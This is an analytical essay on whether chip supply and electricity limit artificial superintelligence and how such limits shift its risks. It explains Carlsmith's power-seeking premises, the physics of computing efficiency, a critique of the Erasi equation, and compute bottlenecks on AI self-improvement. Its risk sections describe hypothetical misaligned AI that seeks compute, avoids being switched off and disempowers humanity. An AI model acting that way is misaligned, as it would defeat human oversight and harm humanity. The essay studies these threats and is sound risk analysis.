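# Energy and Compute as Constraints on Artificial Superintelligence and What They Mean for Its Risks

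## Compute, energy and the risks of superintelligence

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that greatly outperforms humans, including large organisations, at nearly all cognitive tasks. As of late 2026 nobody has built it, though several leading AI companies say they aim to. Their systems run on specialised chips in data centres, the largest of which need about as much electricity as a city. Chips and electricity are both limited. These limits might prevent superintelligence, delay it by some years, or only determine which companies and governments get it first. Each outcome would change the risks differently, and some would increase them.

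How much hardware superintelligence would need depends partly on how it is defined. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), defines artificial superintelligence (ASI) as a system that would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years, and would need perhaps a tenth of the time. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), by contrast, only has to match the median human on most cognitive tasks. The report adds that millions of AGI copies, each running much faster than a person thinks, might together meet the definition of ASI. If so, getting from AGI to ASI depends partly on having enough chips and enough electricity to run them.

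### Loss of control and misuse

An existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Such a loss would occur, for example, if people survived but never regained a say in what happens.

The first of the two main dangers is that people lose control of a misaligned AI, one whose objectives differ from those its designers intended. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, breaks this worry into six premises. The systems in question outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer real power, such as scientific research, hacking or military strategy. They also make and carry out plans, and they model the world well enough to predict what power over people would get them. Carlsmith gives each premise a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones hold:

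1. By 2070 it becomes possible and affordable to build such systems (65%).
2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them (80%).
3. It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy (40%).
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
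5. The power-seeking grows until it has permanently disempowered nearly all of humanity (40%).
6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe (95%).

The product is about 5%. Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10% a year later, and found that pessimistic and optimistic inputs move the original result between roughly 1% and 40%. Because the number is so sensitive to its inputs, the list of premises is more useful than the number, both for locating a disagreement and for finding the premise that a shortage of chips would affect.

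The fourth premise rests on instrumental convergence, the idea that money, energy, computing capacity and not being switched off are useful for almost any objective. A capable planner with a slightly wrong objective therefore has a reason to seek them, even without malice. Extra computing capacity would let such a system run more copies of itself, run them faster and train successors. Carlsmith adds that the system might fail to get this capacity, because chips may be in heavy demand and chip factories cost billions of dollars.

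*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) argues that even a misaligned and acquisitive ASI would not necessarily cause catastrophe. In its model, the ASI chooses between trading with people and stealing from them, depending on its incentives. This is a fair objection to treating catastrophe as automatic. But the incentives may no longer favour trade once the ASI is far stronger than its trading partners, and Carlsmith thinks it unwise to count on them to do so.

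The second danger is misuse, in which people use an AI that obeys them to do harm. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) lists large cyberattacks, new biological weapons, and surveillance and police-state repression that could concentrate power to an extreme degree. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think humanity could probably survive all of these and rank loss of control well above them. That ranking seems reasonable for weapons and cyberattacks, but less so for concentrated power, because a regime that used superintelligence to make itself impossible to remove would meet the definition of an existential catastrophe even if it killed no one.

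### Compute and the power it draws

Compute means computing work or computing capacity. The unit of work is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Capacity is a rate, in operations per second (FLOP/s). Energy comes in joules and power in watts, and one watt is one joule per second. A single conversion connects the computing units to the electrical ones:

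power (watts) = operations per second ÷ operations per joule

As a hypothetical example, a data centre that performs 10²⁰ FLOP/s on chips that manage 10¹² FLOP per joule draws 10⁸ watts, or 100 megawatts, excluding cooling. A job of 10²⁴ FLOP would keep it busy for 10,000 seconds, a little under three hours, and use about 280 megawatt-hours. Chips twice as efficient would double the rate on the same 100 megawatts, so a fixed supply of power does not fix the amount of compute. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so this site would draw as much power as five million brains.

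An AI system's capability depends on its algorithms as well as its physical compute. Better algorithms reach the same result with fewer operations, so effective compute is measured as physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year chips deliver about 1.5 times as much compute per dollar, spending on chips grows 2.5-fold, and algorithms become three times as efficient. Together these increase effective compute 11.25-fold a year, which they round down to tenfold, or one order of magnitude. They consider this conservative, and some estimates put the yearly gain from algorithms alone at sixfold.

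If chips stopped improving and companies stopped buying more of them, better algorithms alone would still triple effective compute every year, increasing it tenfold in a little over two years. This assumes algorithms would keep improving at the same pace, but they might not, because researchers need compute to test their ideas.

It is also unknown how reliably effective compute turns into capability. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that more compute greatly helps with well-structured problems such as chess, coding and theorem proving, but that markets, ecosystems and societies are intrinsically uncertain, so extra reasoning about them soon runs out of reliable information. Genewein and colleagues partly agree, and list unpredictability among the lasting limits on any ASI. This is a good argument against an all-knowing machine, but a much weaker one against Carlsmith's premises,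 which require only that a system outdo the best humans at some of the tasks that bring power.

AI developers use compute in three ways. Training compute builds a model, inference compute runs it, and experimental compute tests research ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cites a finding by the research group Epoch AI that most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments. The three uses affect risk differently. Inference compute determines how many copies of a system can run at once and how fast, while experimental compute affects the pace of further research. A legal cap on the size of training runs does not limit inference. A power shortage limits the total compute available for all three uses, and the company decides which to cut.

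### Ceilings, shortages and deliberate limits

A physical ceiling is a limit set by the laws of physics, which no engineering can remove. One example is Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information. Another is the amount of heat the Earth can absorb, which matters because practically all the electricity a computer draws ends up as heat. In *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) argue that if computation keeps growing exponentially, thermodynamics will constrain AI in the coming decades more than data or capital will.

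Exponential growth may end sooner because of supply constraints, which are shortages of power, chips or money that time and investment can ease. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that power, cooling and data-centre capacity may run short well before fundamental limits become relevant. In the paper's illustration, the step from AGI to ASI takes a hundred times more compute, and the available amount grows at a continuous rate of 0.25 a year, or about 28% annually. With no spare capacity at the start, the step would take some 18 years, however quickly the software improved. If the available amount instead grew 3.75-fold a year, which is the hardware part of the estimate by Genewein and colleagues, the step would take about three and a half years. Nobody has measured the hundredfold requirement, but the gap between the two results suggests how much the timing depends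 on how fast people can build power plants and chip factories.

A deliberate limit is a cap on compute set by a law, a treaty or a company's own policy. Scher and colleagues propose a treaty, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. This cap is strict, since DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. But even a strict cap permits more capable models as algorithms improve. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, then after two years a run just under the cap would match what would have taken about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the outset, which is more than DeepSeek-R1 needed. The proposal therefore also restricts research into better algorithms.

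Physical ceilings, shortages and deliberate limits can be grouped together as "compute limits" for some purposes, but not for assessing risk, because they end in different ways. A physical ceiling is fixed. A shortage eases gradually as high prices attract investment. A deliberate limit can end in an afternoon if a government withdraws from a treaty. If chips have piled up in the meantime, the result may be a compute overhang, a stock of available compute that AI could exploit suddenly. Genewein and colleagues also treat resource shortages and deliberate slowdown as separate bottlenecks. They name efficiency gains and new infrastructure as forces that work against shortages, and economic pressure and international rivalry as forces that work against a deliberate slowdown. A chip shortage also slows safety research along with everything else, whereas a treaty can be written to exempt it.

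### Five questions to ask of any constraint

A risk assessment can put the same five questions to a ceiling, a shortage or a treaty:

1. Does it prevent superintelligence?
2. Does it change the date at which superintelligence arrives?
3. Does it change the speed of the last steps?
4. Does it change who holds superintelligence?
5. Does it change how well people can govern it?

If the answer to the first question is yes, superintelligence itself would no longer be a risk. Some of the dangers in Carlsmith's argument would remain, because the systems it describes can threaten human control even if they fall well short of superintelligence.

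Carlsmith's estimate depends on the date through its first premise, that it will be possible to build the relevant systems by 2070. If a power shortage halved the probability of that premise, from 65% to 32.5%, the overall estimate would also halve, from about 5% to about 2.6%. But a catastrophe in 2080 would be hardly better than one in 2069, and Carlsmith notes that a later cut-off year would raise the estimate again. A delay lowers the total risk only if people use the time to reduce it, or if conditions happen to be better when the delay ends.

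How quickly AI capabilities grow is a separate question from when superintelligence arrives, since a long wait can end in a sudden jump. Carlsmith expects weaker systems to misbehave first, in ways people can notice and correct, but a rapid rise in capability leaves less time to learn from those failures. It could also turn a developer's six-month lead, a modest advantage when progress is slow, into an overwhelming one.

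Who holds superintelligence matters most for misuse, but it also affects loss of control, because developers differ in how much risk they will accept and a careless one puts pressure on the rest. Regulators could govern superintelligence through the hardware it needs. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could verify a treaty because frontier AI needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips from a concentrated supply chain. Regulators would lose much of that advantage if better algorithms let someone build a dangerous system on a few dozen chips.

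A single constraint can lower one risk and raise another. If chip factories fall behind demand for five years, total compute grows more slowly, superintelligence probably arrives later, and safety researchers gain time. But newcomers also cannot buy chips, so the companies that already own large stocks face fewer rivals. According to Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves its own algorithms faster and faster with no added hardware, would give power to the owners of existing chips and algorithms, most likely in the United States and conceivably in one company. In that case, the chip shortage would have kept competitors out while barely slowing the leader.

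If further progress does need new chips, the same shortage lowers the risk on two of the five questions, because progress is slower and influence over it is less concentrated. Improvement has to wait for factories that take years to build, whereas training a new model takes about three months. Countries that make chips and chip-making equipment, such as Taiwan and the Netherlands, also gain influence over the result. Forethought still sees a drawback on the question of who ends up in control. A race to build factories may favour states that can expand their industry quickly under permissive rules, and authoritarian governments may be better at that.

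## Whether physics puts superintelligence out of reach

If physics ruled out superintelligence, nobody would need to ask when it will arrive or who will control it. People have offered two arguments that it does. The first is based on the minimum energy that ordinary computing must use. This minimum is real, but it is far below what today's computers use. In the second, people start from the human brain, which runs on about as much power as a dim light bulb, and conclude that a machine able to outthink humanity would need far more electricity than any country generates. Estimates from this comparison range from a few kilowatts to a noticeable share of the Sun's output, depending on how much computing one assumes a brain does.

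### The energy cost of erasing a bit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing information has an unavoidable energy cost. A memory cell that might hold either a 0 or a 1 has two possible states, and erasing it leaves only one. The cell's entropy, which measures how many states it might be in, therefore falls by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin). The second law of thermodynamics does not let total entropy fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much as the cell loses. They do so by absorbing heat, and the heat required is the entropy gained multiplied by the temperature T:

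energy per bit erased ≥ k × T × ln 2

At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, this comes to 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693, or about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. One joule is enough for roughly 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures. Cooling the computer lowers T, but on Earth this saves no energy overall, because the refrigerator uses at least as much as the colder chip saves. Some have criticized the principle, but *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) found that experts widely accept it and that several experiments support it.

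Ordinary chips erase bits all the time. An AND gate, a basic component of processors, outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. If it outputs 0, the inputs may have been 0 and 0, 0 and 1, or 1 and 0, and it is impossible to tell which from the output alone. According to *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016), most processors discard many bits every clock cycle, up to one per gate.

Converting Landauer's limit into a limit on FLOP per joule requires knowing how many bits an operation erases. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates that an operation on two 8-bit numbers erases about ten bits, eight because it returns only one 8-bit number and a few more in the intermediate steps. This gives a ceiling of about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule, some 6.5 orders of magnitude above the roughly 10¹³ that chips achieved at the time.

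Ten erasures per operation is an optimistic assumption. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the most efficient current digital designs erase about 8n² bits to multiply two n-bit numbers, or 512 bits for 8-bit numbers. At 512 erasures per operation, the ceiling drops to about 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per joule, and the gap shrinks to a little under five orders of magnitude.

Present chip technology will probably stop improving well before it reaches either figure. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates how efficient CMOS chips, the standard type, could become. A transistor that switched at Landauer's limit would be unreliable, so a practical one needs perhaps ten to a hundred times as much energy. Even a very lean design switches somewhere between 30 and 3,000 transistors for each 4-bit operation. It also has to charge the wires between them,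 which in modern chips probably use more energy than the transistors do.

Ho and colleagues repeatedly drew random values for each of these quantities from a plausible range and arrived at a central estimate equivalent to 2.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per joule at 16-bit precision. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip when they wrote, achieved about 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP per joule. That leaves room for a roughly 200-fold improvement, with a standard deviation of about a factor of five.

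Both ceilings apply only to chips that erase bits and release the energy as heat. A reversible computer would avoid this by keeping enough information to reconstruct its inputs from its outputs. A multiplier, for example, could keep one of the two numbers it had multiplied. Since this extra information would soon fill the memory, the machine would copy out its answer, then run the calculation backwards to clear the rest. Carlsmith reports that the extra time and circuitry would be fairly modest, but the hardware would be extremely hard to build. It would have to recover almost all the energy used in each switching operation, and so far engineers can reduce the losses only by giving up speed.

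Hardware could still improve greatly without reversible computing. Carlsmith calculated that each operation on Nvidia's older V100 chip used about a billion times the minimum energy needed to erase one bit.

### How much room remains

Besides more efficient chips, better software and greater chip production can increase effective compute. Forethought also estimates how far these two could go before reaching physical limits, leaving aside regulation, cost and other human obstacles.

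Its software estimate starts with the roughly 10²⁴ FLOP that a person's lifetime learning takes, which is what a brain performing 10¹⁵ operations per second would do in about 30 years. Forethought expected GPT-6, then hypothetical, to need about 10²⁹ FLOP of training, assuming the step from GPT-4 to GPT-6 would be as large as the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4. If each operation in the model were as useful as one in the brain, the model would learn five orders of magnitude less efficiently than a person.

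The brain is not the limit either. People spend little of their lives in focused study, much of what they study could be better, and evolution had to build the brain out of living cells. Forethought allows another four to ten orders of magnitude for improving on these constraints, which brings the total to between nine and fifteen, with a midpoint of twelve.

This is the least certain of the estimates. The range of four to ten orders of magnitude is largely a judgement, and its two ends differ by a factor of a million. The estimate also depends on how much computing the brain does. If the brain performs 10¹⁷ operations per second instead of 10¹⁵, learning over a lifetime takes 10²⁶ FLOP and the software headroom shrinks by two orders of magnitude.

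Forethought estimates, from the work of Ho and colleagues, that chip technology could improve by two orders of magnitude, or by about six in total if chips approach Landauer's limit. It bases its estimate for chip production on how much energy AI could use. AI chips consumed about 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity in early 2025, and a hundredfold increase would bring them to between 10% and 30%. Solar power on Earth could raise the economy's total energy supply about 3,000-fold. Together, these increases give a factor of 300,000, or about five orders of magnitude. Capturing all the Sun's output would add nine more, so an AI could gain enormously from solar energy.

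The estimated gains in effective compute total 12 orders of magnitude from software alone, 18 with better chips, 23 with all the energy available on Earth and 32 with all the Sun's energy. Forethought calls this a rough research note and says it has less confidence than usual in the methods. But even if software delivers only half the estimated gain, chips stop at the CMOS limit, and AI never gets more than 10% to 30% of today's electricity supply, that would still leave room for a gain of ten orders of magnitude, or ten billion times the effective compute of early 2025.

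Whether ten billion times is enough depends on how much computing a superintelligence would need. According to the best-known estimate, it would need far too much.

### The Erasi equation

Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, argue that energy makes superintelligence highly unlikely in the foreseeable future. They call their formula the Erasi equation, for "Energy Requirement of Artificial SuperIntelligence":

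power needed = power of one brain × efficiency gap × number of brains × margin of superiority

Each term is a separate premise:

1. A human brain uses 12 watts.
2. Computers need 2.7 × 10¹³ times as much power as a brain to do the same computing.
3. A superintelligence would have to outdo humanity as a whole, which means 8 billion brains.
4. It would have to outdo them by a factor of three, because a chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of a human's.

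The product is 7.8 × 10²⁴ watts, or about 2% of the Sun's output. A machine that had to outdo only one person would need 9.7 × 10¹⁴ watts. Even this smaller figure is about 800 times the generating capacity of the United States in early 2022, which was about 1.2 × 10¹² watts.

Stiefel and Coggan's argument is about present-day chips, and they do not claim that superintelligence is impossible in principle. Their first premise implies that it is possible. Three times 8 billion brains at 12 watts each would use 288 gigawatts, about a quarter of American generating capacity. Brains are physical objects, so the laws of physics evidently permit that much intelligence on that much power. The argument depends almost entirely on the second premise.

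That premise comes from the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate a mouse's brain in great biological detail. One simulation covered 10 million neurons, drew 270 kilowatts and took more than eight hours to reproduce one second of activity. Scaling the power by neuron count gives 2.7 megawatts for a whole mouse brain, which has ten times as many neurons as the simulation, and 2.7 gigawatts for a human brain, which has a thousand times as many as a mouse's. Stiefel and Coggan compare this with the human brain's 12 watts and get a ratio of 9 × 10⁸. They then multiply the ratio by 30,000 because the simulation ran about that many times slower than a living brain.

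The division is wrong, because 2.7 gigawatts divided by 12 watts is 2.25 × 10⁸, a quarter of the published figure. Correcting it reduces the efficiency gap to about 6.75 × 10¹² and the two power estimates to 1.9 × 10²⁴ and 2.4 × 10¹⁴ watts. This barely improves the prospects for superintelligence, since the smaller estimate is still 200 times American generating capacity.

However, correcting the sum shows that the brain's efficiency, oddly, has no effect on the equation's result. The formula multiplies by the brain's 12 watts after the efficiency gap has already divided by them, so they cancel out. The result is the power needed to run the Blue Brain simulation at full speed, scaled up to a human brain and then to 24 billion human brains.

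### Whether a machine must compute as much as a brain

This argument therefore depends on whether a detailed cell simulation is a fair measure of what intelligence requires. Stiefel and Coggan think it is, because they believe a machine can equal human intelligence only if it performs computations of the same complexity at the same rate. They rule out clever programming as a shortcut, arguing by analogy that a car and an ox, though different, must do the same work to pull a cart a given distance.

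Two programs can reach the same answer with very different amounts of work. The method taught in school for multiplying two square tables of numbers with n rows each takes about n³ steps. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) lists, among several recent AI discoveries, a method whose steps grow only as n to the power 9/4. For tables with a million rows, the exponents alone imply a saving of about 30,000-fold, although overheads may cancel much of it in practice.

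Brains can also be less efficient than computers. Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the Brain and AI*, notes that sorting a thousand items takes a person about an hour and a computer microseconds. People are slow because they must use general-purpose thought, which represents each item far more redundantly than the task requires. Humans did not evolve to do this kind of sorting, however, so the comparison favors the computer.

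Recognising objects is a fairer test, because animals have always needed to do it. Carlsmith starts with an image classifier that needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to label ten pictures a second. He scales this up to a whole brain, adjusting for the small part of the visual system that does comparable work and for the classifier's failings, and gets a range of 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He says the adjustments are largely guesses.

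The estimate based on the Blue Brain simulation is much higher. Scaled to a human brain and run at full speed, the simulation would take over 4 × 10²³ FLOP/s. Under Landauer's limit, a brain running on 20 watts at body temperature can erase at most 7 × 10²¹ bits per second, so the simulation would perform about 60 floating-point operations for every bit the brain could erase. This doesn't quite rule out the estimate, because a brain might do some of its computing without erasing bits. But several of the physicists and other experts Carlsmith consulted considered that unlikely, given how much energy neurons waste.

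The mismatch arises because the project built its simulation to study biology, which involves much more than thinking. Simulating the electric currents in every transistor of a processor likewise takes vastly more computing than the processor itself performs, so the reasoning behind the Erasi equation would imply that the processor is far more efficient than itself.

Stiefel and Coggan reply that the simulation is, if anything, too simple, since it omits much of the chemistry inside and between cells. Some evidence supports them. Carlsmith notes that artificial networks trained to predict the output of a single detailed neuron model need surprisingly large amounts of compute, though the networks may be bigger than necessary. However, most of the omitted mechanisms seem to require little extra computing. Many chemical signals spread slowly and act on whole groups of cells. Glia, the brain's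 non-neuronal cells, are about as numerous as neurons, so if each took as much computing as a neuron, including them would probably less than double the total.

Stiefel and Coggan acknowledge that a program imitating the brain's function without its precise biology might reduce the power needed by a factor of a thousand, but they say this would not solve the problem. But with that reduction and the corrected arithmetic, the one-person version of the equation gives 240 gigawatts, a fifth of American generating capacity.

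AI systems in ordinary data centres have done things that should be far out of reach according to the equation. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-produced proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, along with a computer-checkable version. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximation methods is as hard as solving some of the hardest problems in computer science. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for many years, told Aaronson that the AI's proof is horribly written and depends on a bizarre, completely new construction.

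According to the corrected Erasi figures, matching one human brain in real time takes about 8 × 10¹³ watts. At that rate, a one-gigawatt data centre running for a year would produce the equivalent of about six and a half minutes of one person's thought, too little for anyone to prove the Unique Games Conjecture.

Stiefel and Coggan anticipate this kind of example and say that success in a limited domain proves nothing about intelligence equal to a human's, which must include agency and the ability to adapt. That is fair, and proving a precisely stated theorem does not establish that a data centre can run a superintelligence. Still, a machine has outdone leading specialists at very demanding intellectual work with less computing than simulating a brain would take, which is already significant for the risk of losing control.

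### The equation with a different brain estimate

The Erasi equation is still useful as a template because anyone can put other numbers into it. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared several ways of estimating how much compute would match the brain's abilities. One method added up the compute needed to reproduce the brain's signalling in enough detail to preserve those abilities. Others were based on machine vision or the brain's energy budget.

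The brain has about 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons, and each receives about one signal per second, according to figures that Sandberg attributes to Karlheinz Meier. A simple version of the signalling estimate counts one floating-point operation per signal, which gives 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Carlsmith thinks this is more likely than not to be enough, considers anything from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s plausible, and gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. These estimates assume that suitable software exists, and writing it may be the hardest part.

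A brain-equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s draws 1,000 watts on chips that perform 10¹² FLOP per joule, which are a little less efficient than an H100. That is about as much power as an electric heater uses, and about 80 times what Stiefel and Coggan allow for a real brain. Under their other premises, three times 8 billion brain-equivalents would need 24 terawatts (TW). Humanity currently uses about 20 TW from all energy sources.

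So the estimate falls from a fraction of the Sun's output to slightly more than present world energy use, about 80 billion times less than the corrected original. Most of the drop comes from assuming that a brain-equivalent needs about 400 million times fewer operations. The remaining factor of nearly 200 comes from more efficient chips, since the Blue Brain hardware performed only about 5 × 10⁹ FLOP per joule.

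The 24 TW result is very sensitive to its inputs. Each row below changes one part of the calculation, except the last, which replaces both the number of brains and the factor of three.

| What changes | New value | Power needed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 24 TW |
| Brain estimate, low end of Carlsmith's range | 10¹³ FLOP/s | 240 gigawatts |
| Brain estimate, high end of the range | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 2,400 TW |
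| Brain estimate, Carlsmith's unlikely extreme | 10²¹ FLOP/s | 24 million TW |
| Chips at the CMOS limit of Ho and colleagues | 2.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per joule | about 80 gigawatts |
| Chips at Forethought's version of Landauer's limit | 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule | 0.8 megawatts |
| Outdoing one person instead of 8 billion | 3 brain-equivalents | 3 kilowatts |
| Outdoing 50,000 experts at ten times their speed | 500,000 brain-equivalents | 500 megawatts |

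The last row roughly follows Google DeepMind's definition of superintelligence. Half a gigawatt is well within what a single large data centre can draw. At the other extreme, if the brain needs 10²¹ FLOP/s, a system three times as capable as all humanity would need more than a hundred times the power of the sunlight that strikes the Earth. Even then, one brain-equivalent would need only a gigawatt.

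These figures exclude training and count only the arithmetic needed to run a system. Carlsmith warns that a machine must also store enough information and move it quickly enough, or its processors will sit idle.

Money would limit the full 24 TW version before energy did. It would take about 24 billion H100 chips. At the 2023 price of $30,000 each given by Ho and colleagues, these would cost $720 trillion, several times the world's annual economic output. They estimate that the electricity to run one chip for five years costs about $3,000, a tenth of the chip's price.

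### Krauss's objection and Sandberg's reply

The physicist Lawrence Krauss had made a similar argument in 2015, which Sandberg quotes and answers. Krauss claimed that a computer with the storage and processing power of a human mind would need more than 10 terawatts, while the brain uses about 10 watts. Closing that trillionfold gap would take about 40 doublings of efficiency, or 120 years at one doubling every three years. Krauss doubted that computers could keep improving for that long without a fundamental change in how they work.

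Sandberg's reply first addresses Krauss's figure of 10 TW. Computers at the time used an average of about 25 billionths of a joule per operation. If Krauss had such computers in mind, 10 TW corresponds to 4 × 10²⁰ operations per second, which is more than most estimates of what the brain does. The average was also misleading, because it included many old and inefficient machines. A good graphics chip of the day used 0.04 billionths of a joule per operation, so that rate would have required about 16 gigawatts. With H100s, it would require about 290 megawatts.

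Krauss was closer to right than Sandberg about how fast efficiency improves. Sandberg objected that it doubles every 1.57 years, but Ho and colleagues cite a doubling time of about 2.7 years since 2000. The starting point was a larger mistake than the rate of improvement.

Sandberg also rejects the whole approach of assuming some number of operations for a brain and then working out the energy, which he writes "will give you any answer you want". The brain proves that intelligence is possible at 20 watts, but not that intelligence requires everything neurons do. A machine might need to handle only the higher-level ideas and not the billions of nerve impulses underneath. Until people understand intelligence well enough to know what it requires, energy estimates are too loose to be reassuring. A distant date would not remove the danger either, since making AI safe might take just as long. This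 argument seems right, but the same uncertainty should also make people wary of treating 1,000 watts per brain as an established fact.

### Whether energy limits superintelligence but not human-level AI

Jacob Cannell, an AI researcher who has written at length about the brain's efficiency, takes a position between these two. Cannell thinks energy does not tightly constrain the first human-level AI. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, a brain-equivalent that draws 1,000 watts uses about $880 of electricity a year, much less than a salary. Renting the chips costs more, perhaps $20,000 a year by Cannell's estimate, but many employers would still pay it.

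Cannell argues that superintelligence is different because a system that could clearly overpower humanity would need to do more computing than humanity does. Cannell also argues that the world's power supply could not support artificial networks with much more computing capacity than all living brains combined. The earlier figures agree fairly well. At 1,000 watts per brain-equivalent, the world's entire energy use of 20 TW could run 20 billion brain-equivalents, or two and a half for each person alive.

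Cannell also doubts that such a system could think much faster. A single graphics chip may match the brain in operations per second, but it has about a thousandth of the memory and memory bandwidth. A brain-sized network therefore has to be spread across about a thousand chips. Those chips can run around a thousand copies of the network at roughly the speed of human thought, and adding chips increases the number of copies but not their speed. Hardware that combines memory and processing, as brains do, might eventually avoid this limit.

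Critics answered that a superintelligence could be the size of a factory and use more power than the brain's 20 watts. A jet may use more energy than a bird to fly a mile, but it is faster and carries hundreds of people. Cannell accepts that extra power can make up for some inefficiency, but replies that electricity still costs money and will become a larger share of the total cost as chips get cheaper.

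If a brain-equivalent takes something like 1,000 watts, the factory-sized machine is enough to answer the claim that energy rules out superintelligence. One gigawatt would then run a million brain-equivalents, which, unlike the world's 8 billion people, could all have expert training, work without sleep and pursue the same plan. One critic noted that the rocket company SpaceX and an equally large group of schoolchildren burn about the same number of calories, but only SpaceX can reach orbit. An AI might become impossible to stop long before it did as much computing as the human race.

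Cannell's argument is stronger against a sudden leap on existing hardware. In some accounts of AI risk, a slightly superhuman system rewrites its own code and becomes a million times more capable on the computers it already has. Cannell thinks neural networks are already close to the most efficient way of learning, which would leave no room for such a jump. Forethought's estimate of twelve orders of magnitude of improvement from software implies that there is plenty of room. The disagreement is about how good algorithms can get, so physics does not settle it.

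## Whether scarce compute stops AI from improving itself

Even if algorithms have a lot of room to improve, finding the improvements takes compute. Researchers can rarely work out on paper whether a new training method will help, so they train one model with it and one without, and compare the two.

The main argument against a software intelligence explosion is that a shortage of chips would limit how fast AI could improve itself. If a company replaced its few thousand researchers with a million equally good AI systems but bought no new chips, the systems would soon have far more ideas than the company could test. They could choose experiments more carefully, write faster code and stop failing runs early. Once they had made all such savings, further progress would depend on the number of chips. Progress might then slow, because researchers find the easy improvements first and each later one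 takes more experiments.

### A ceiling on the speed of research

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) puts numbers on the argument. It uses the constant-elasticity production function, a formula with which economists normally relate a country's output to its labour and machinery:

Y = [a × K^ρ + (1 − a) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace at which algorithms improve, K is the compute available for research, and L is the amount of thinking that people or AI put into it. The weight a sets the relative importance of the two inputs, and Forethought sets it to 0.5. The result then depends on ρ (rho), which determines how well one input can replace the other. Economists more often quote the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which equals 1 ÷ (1 − ρ). The inputs are complements, like cooks and stoves, when σ is below 1 (so ρ is negative), and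 substitutes when σ is above 1.

Let K, L and Y all equal 1 today, then hold compute at 1 and add AI researchers. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks as L grows, and with unlimited researchers it vanishes. Only the compute term remains, and since 1 raised to any power is 1, the formula reduces to:

maximum speed = 0.5^(1/ρ)

For ρ = −1, the ceiling is 0.5^(−1), or 2, so research could never go more than twice as fast as today, no matter how many AI researchers there were or how clever they were. The ceiling rises steeply as ρ approaches zero. At zero, the formula becomes Y = √(K × L), which has no ceiling.

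| ρ | σ | Speed with 1,000 times the labour | Maximum speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 10 | 32 |
| 0 | 1 | 32 | none |

Forethought reports that economists' estimates of ρ run from −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the ceiling between about 2 and 100. Epoch AI has pointed to a study of American manufacturing that found an elasticity of 0.7, or a ρ of about −0.4. Epoch thought this would be enough to end a software explosion before efficiency improved tenfold.

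Even with a low ceiling on how much extra labour can speed up research, progress could be fast. With ρ at −0.4, a thousand times as much labour would fit nearly five years of research into one. Algorithms would become about 200 times as efficient that year instead of three times, at least until ideas got harder to find. That is far more than the roughly tenfold yearly gain from software, chips and spending together.

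### Why the ceiling could be higher

Forethought thinks ρ for AI research is probably between −0.2 and 0, closer to zero than most economic estimates. One reason is that those estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to machinery varied by about a factor of two. In a software explosion the ratio would rise by a factor of thousands or millions, and nobody has checked whether the formula holds over such a range.

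Most of the estimates also cover short periods. A factory that doubles its staff this year cannot do much with the extra workers until it rearranges production, but over decades firms find ways to use the labour they have. Long-run data on economic growth fit a ρ of about zero. Forethought suggests that fast-thinking AI researchers might need only days or weeks to reorganise their work around plentiful labour and scarce chips. This is speculative, since they might have to run experiments to find the best way of working.

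Economists' data also measure the effect of adding workers, but AI systems that do research could become smarter and faster as well as more numerous. In a survey of eight AI researchers cited by Forethought, the median guess was that AI progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but few people would expect a similar gain from better workers on an assembly line.

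A stronger reply is that compute matters only because it is needed to run experiments, and each experiment can come to need less of it. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. The number of experiments would then grow throughout the intelligence explosion even if the number of chips stayed the same.

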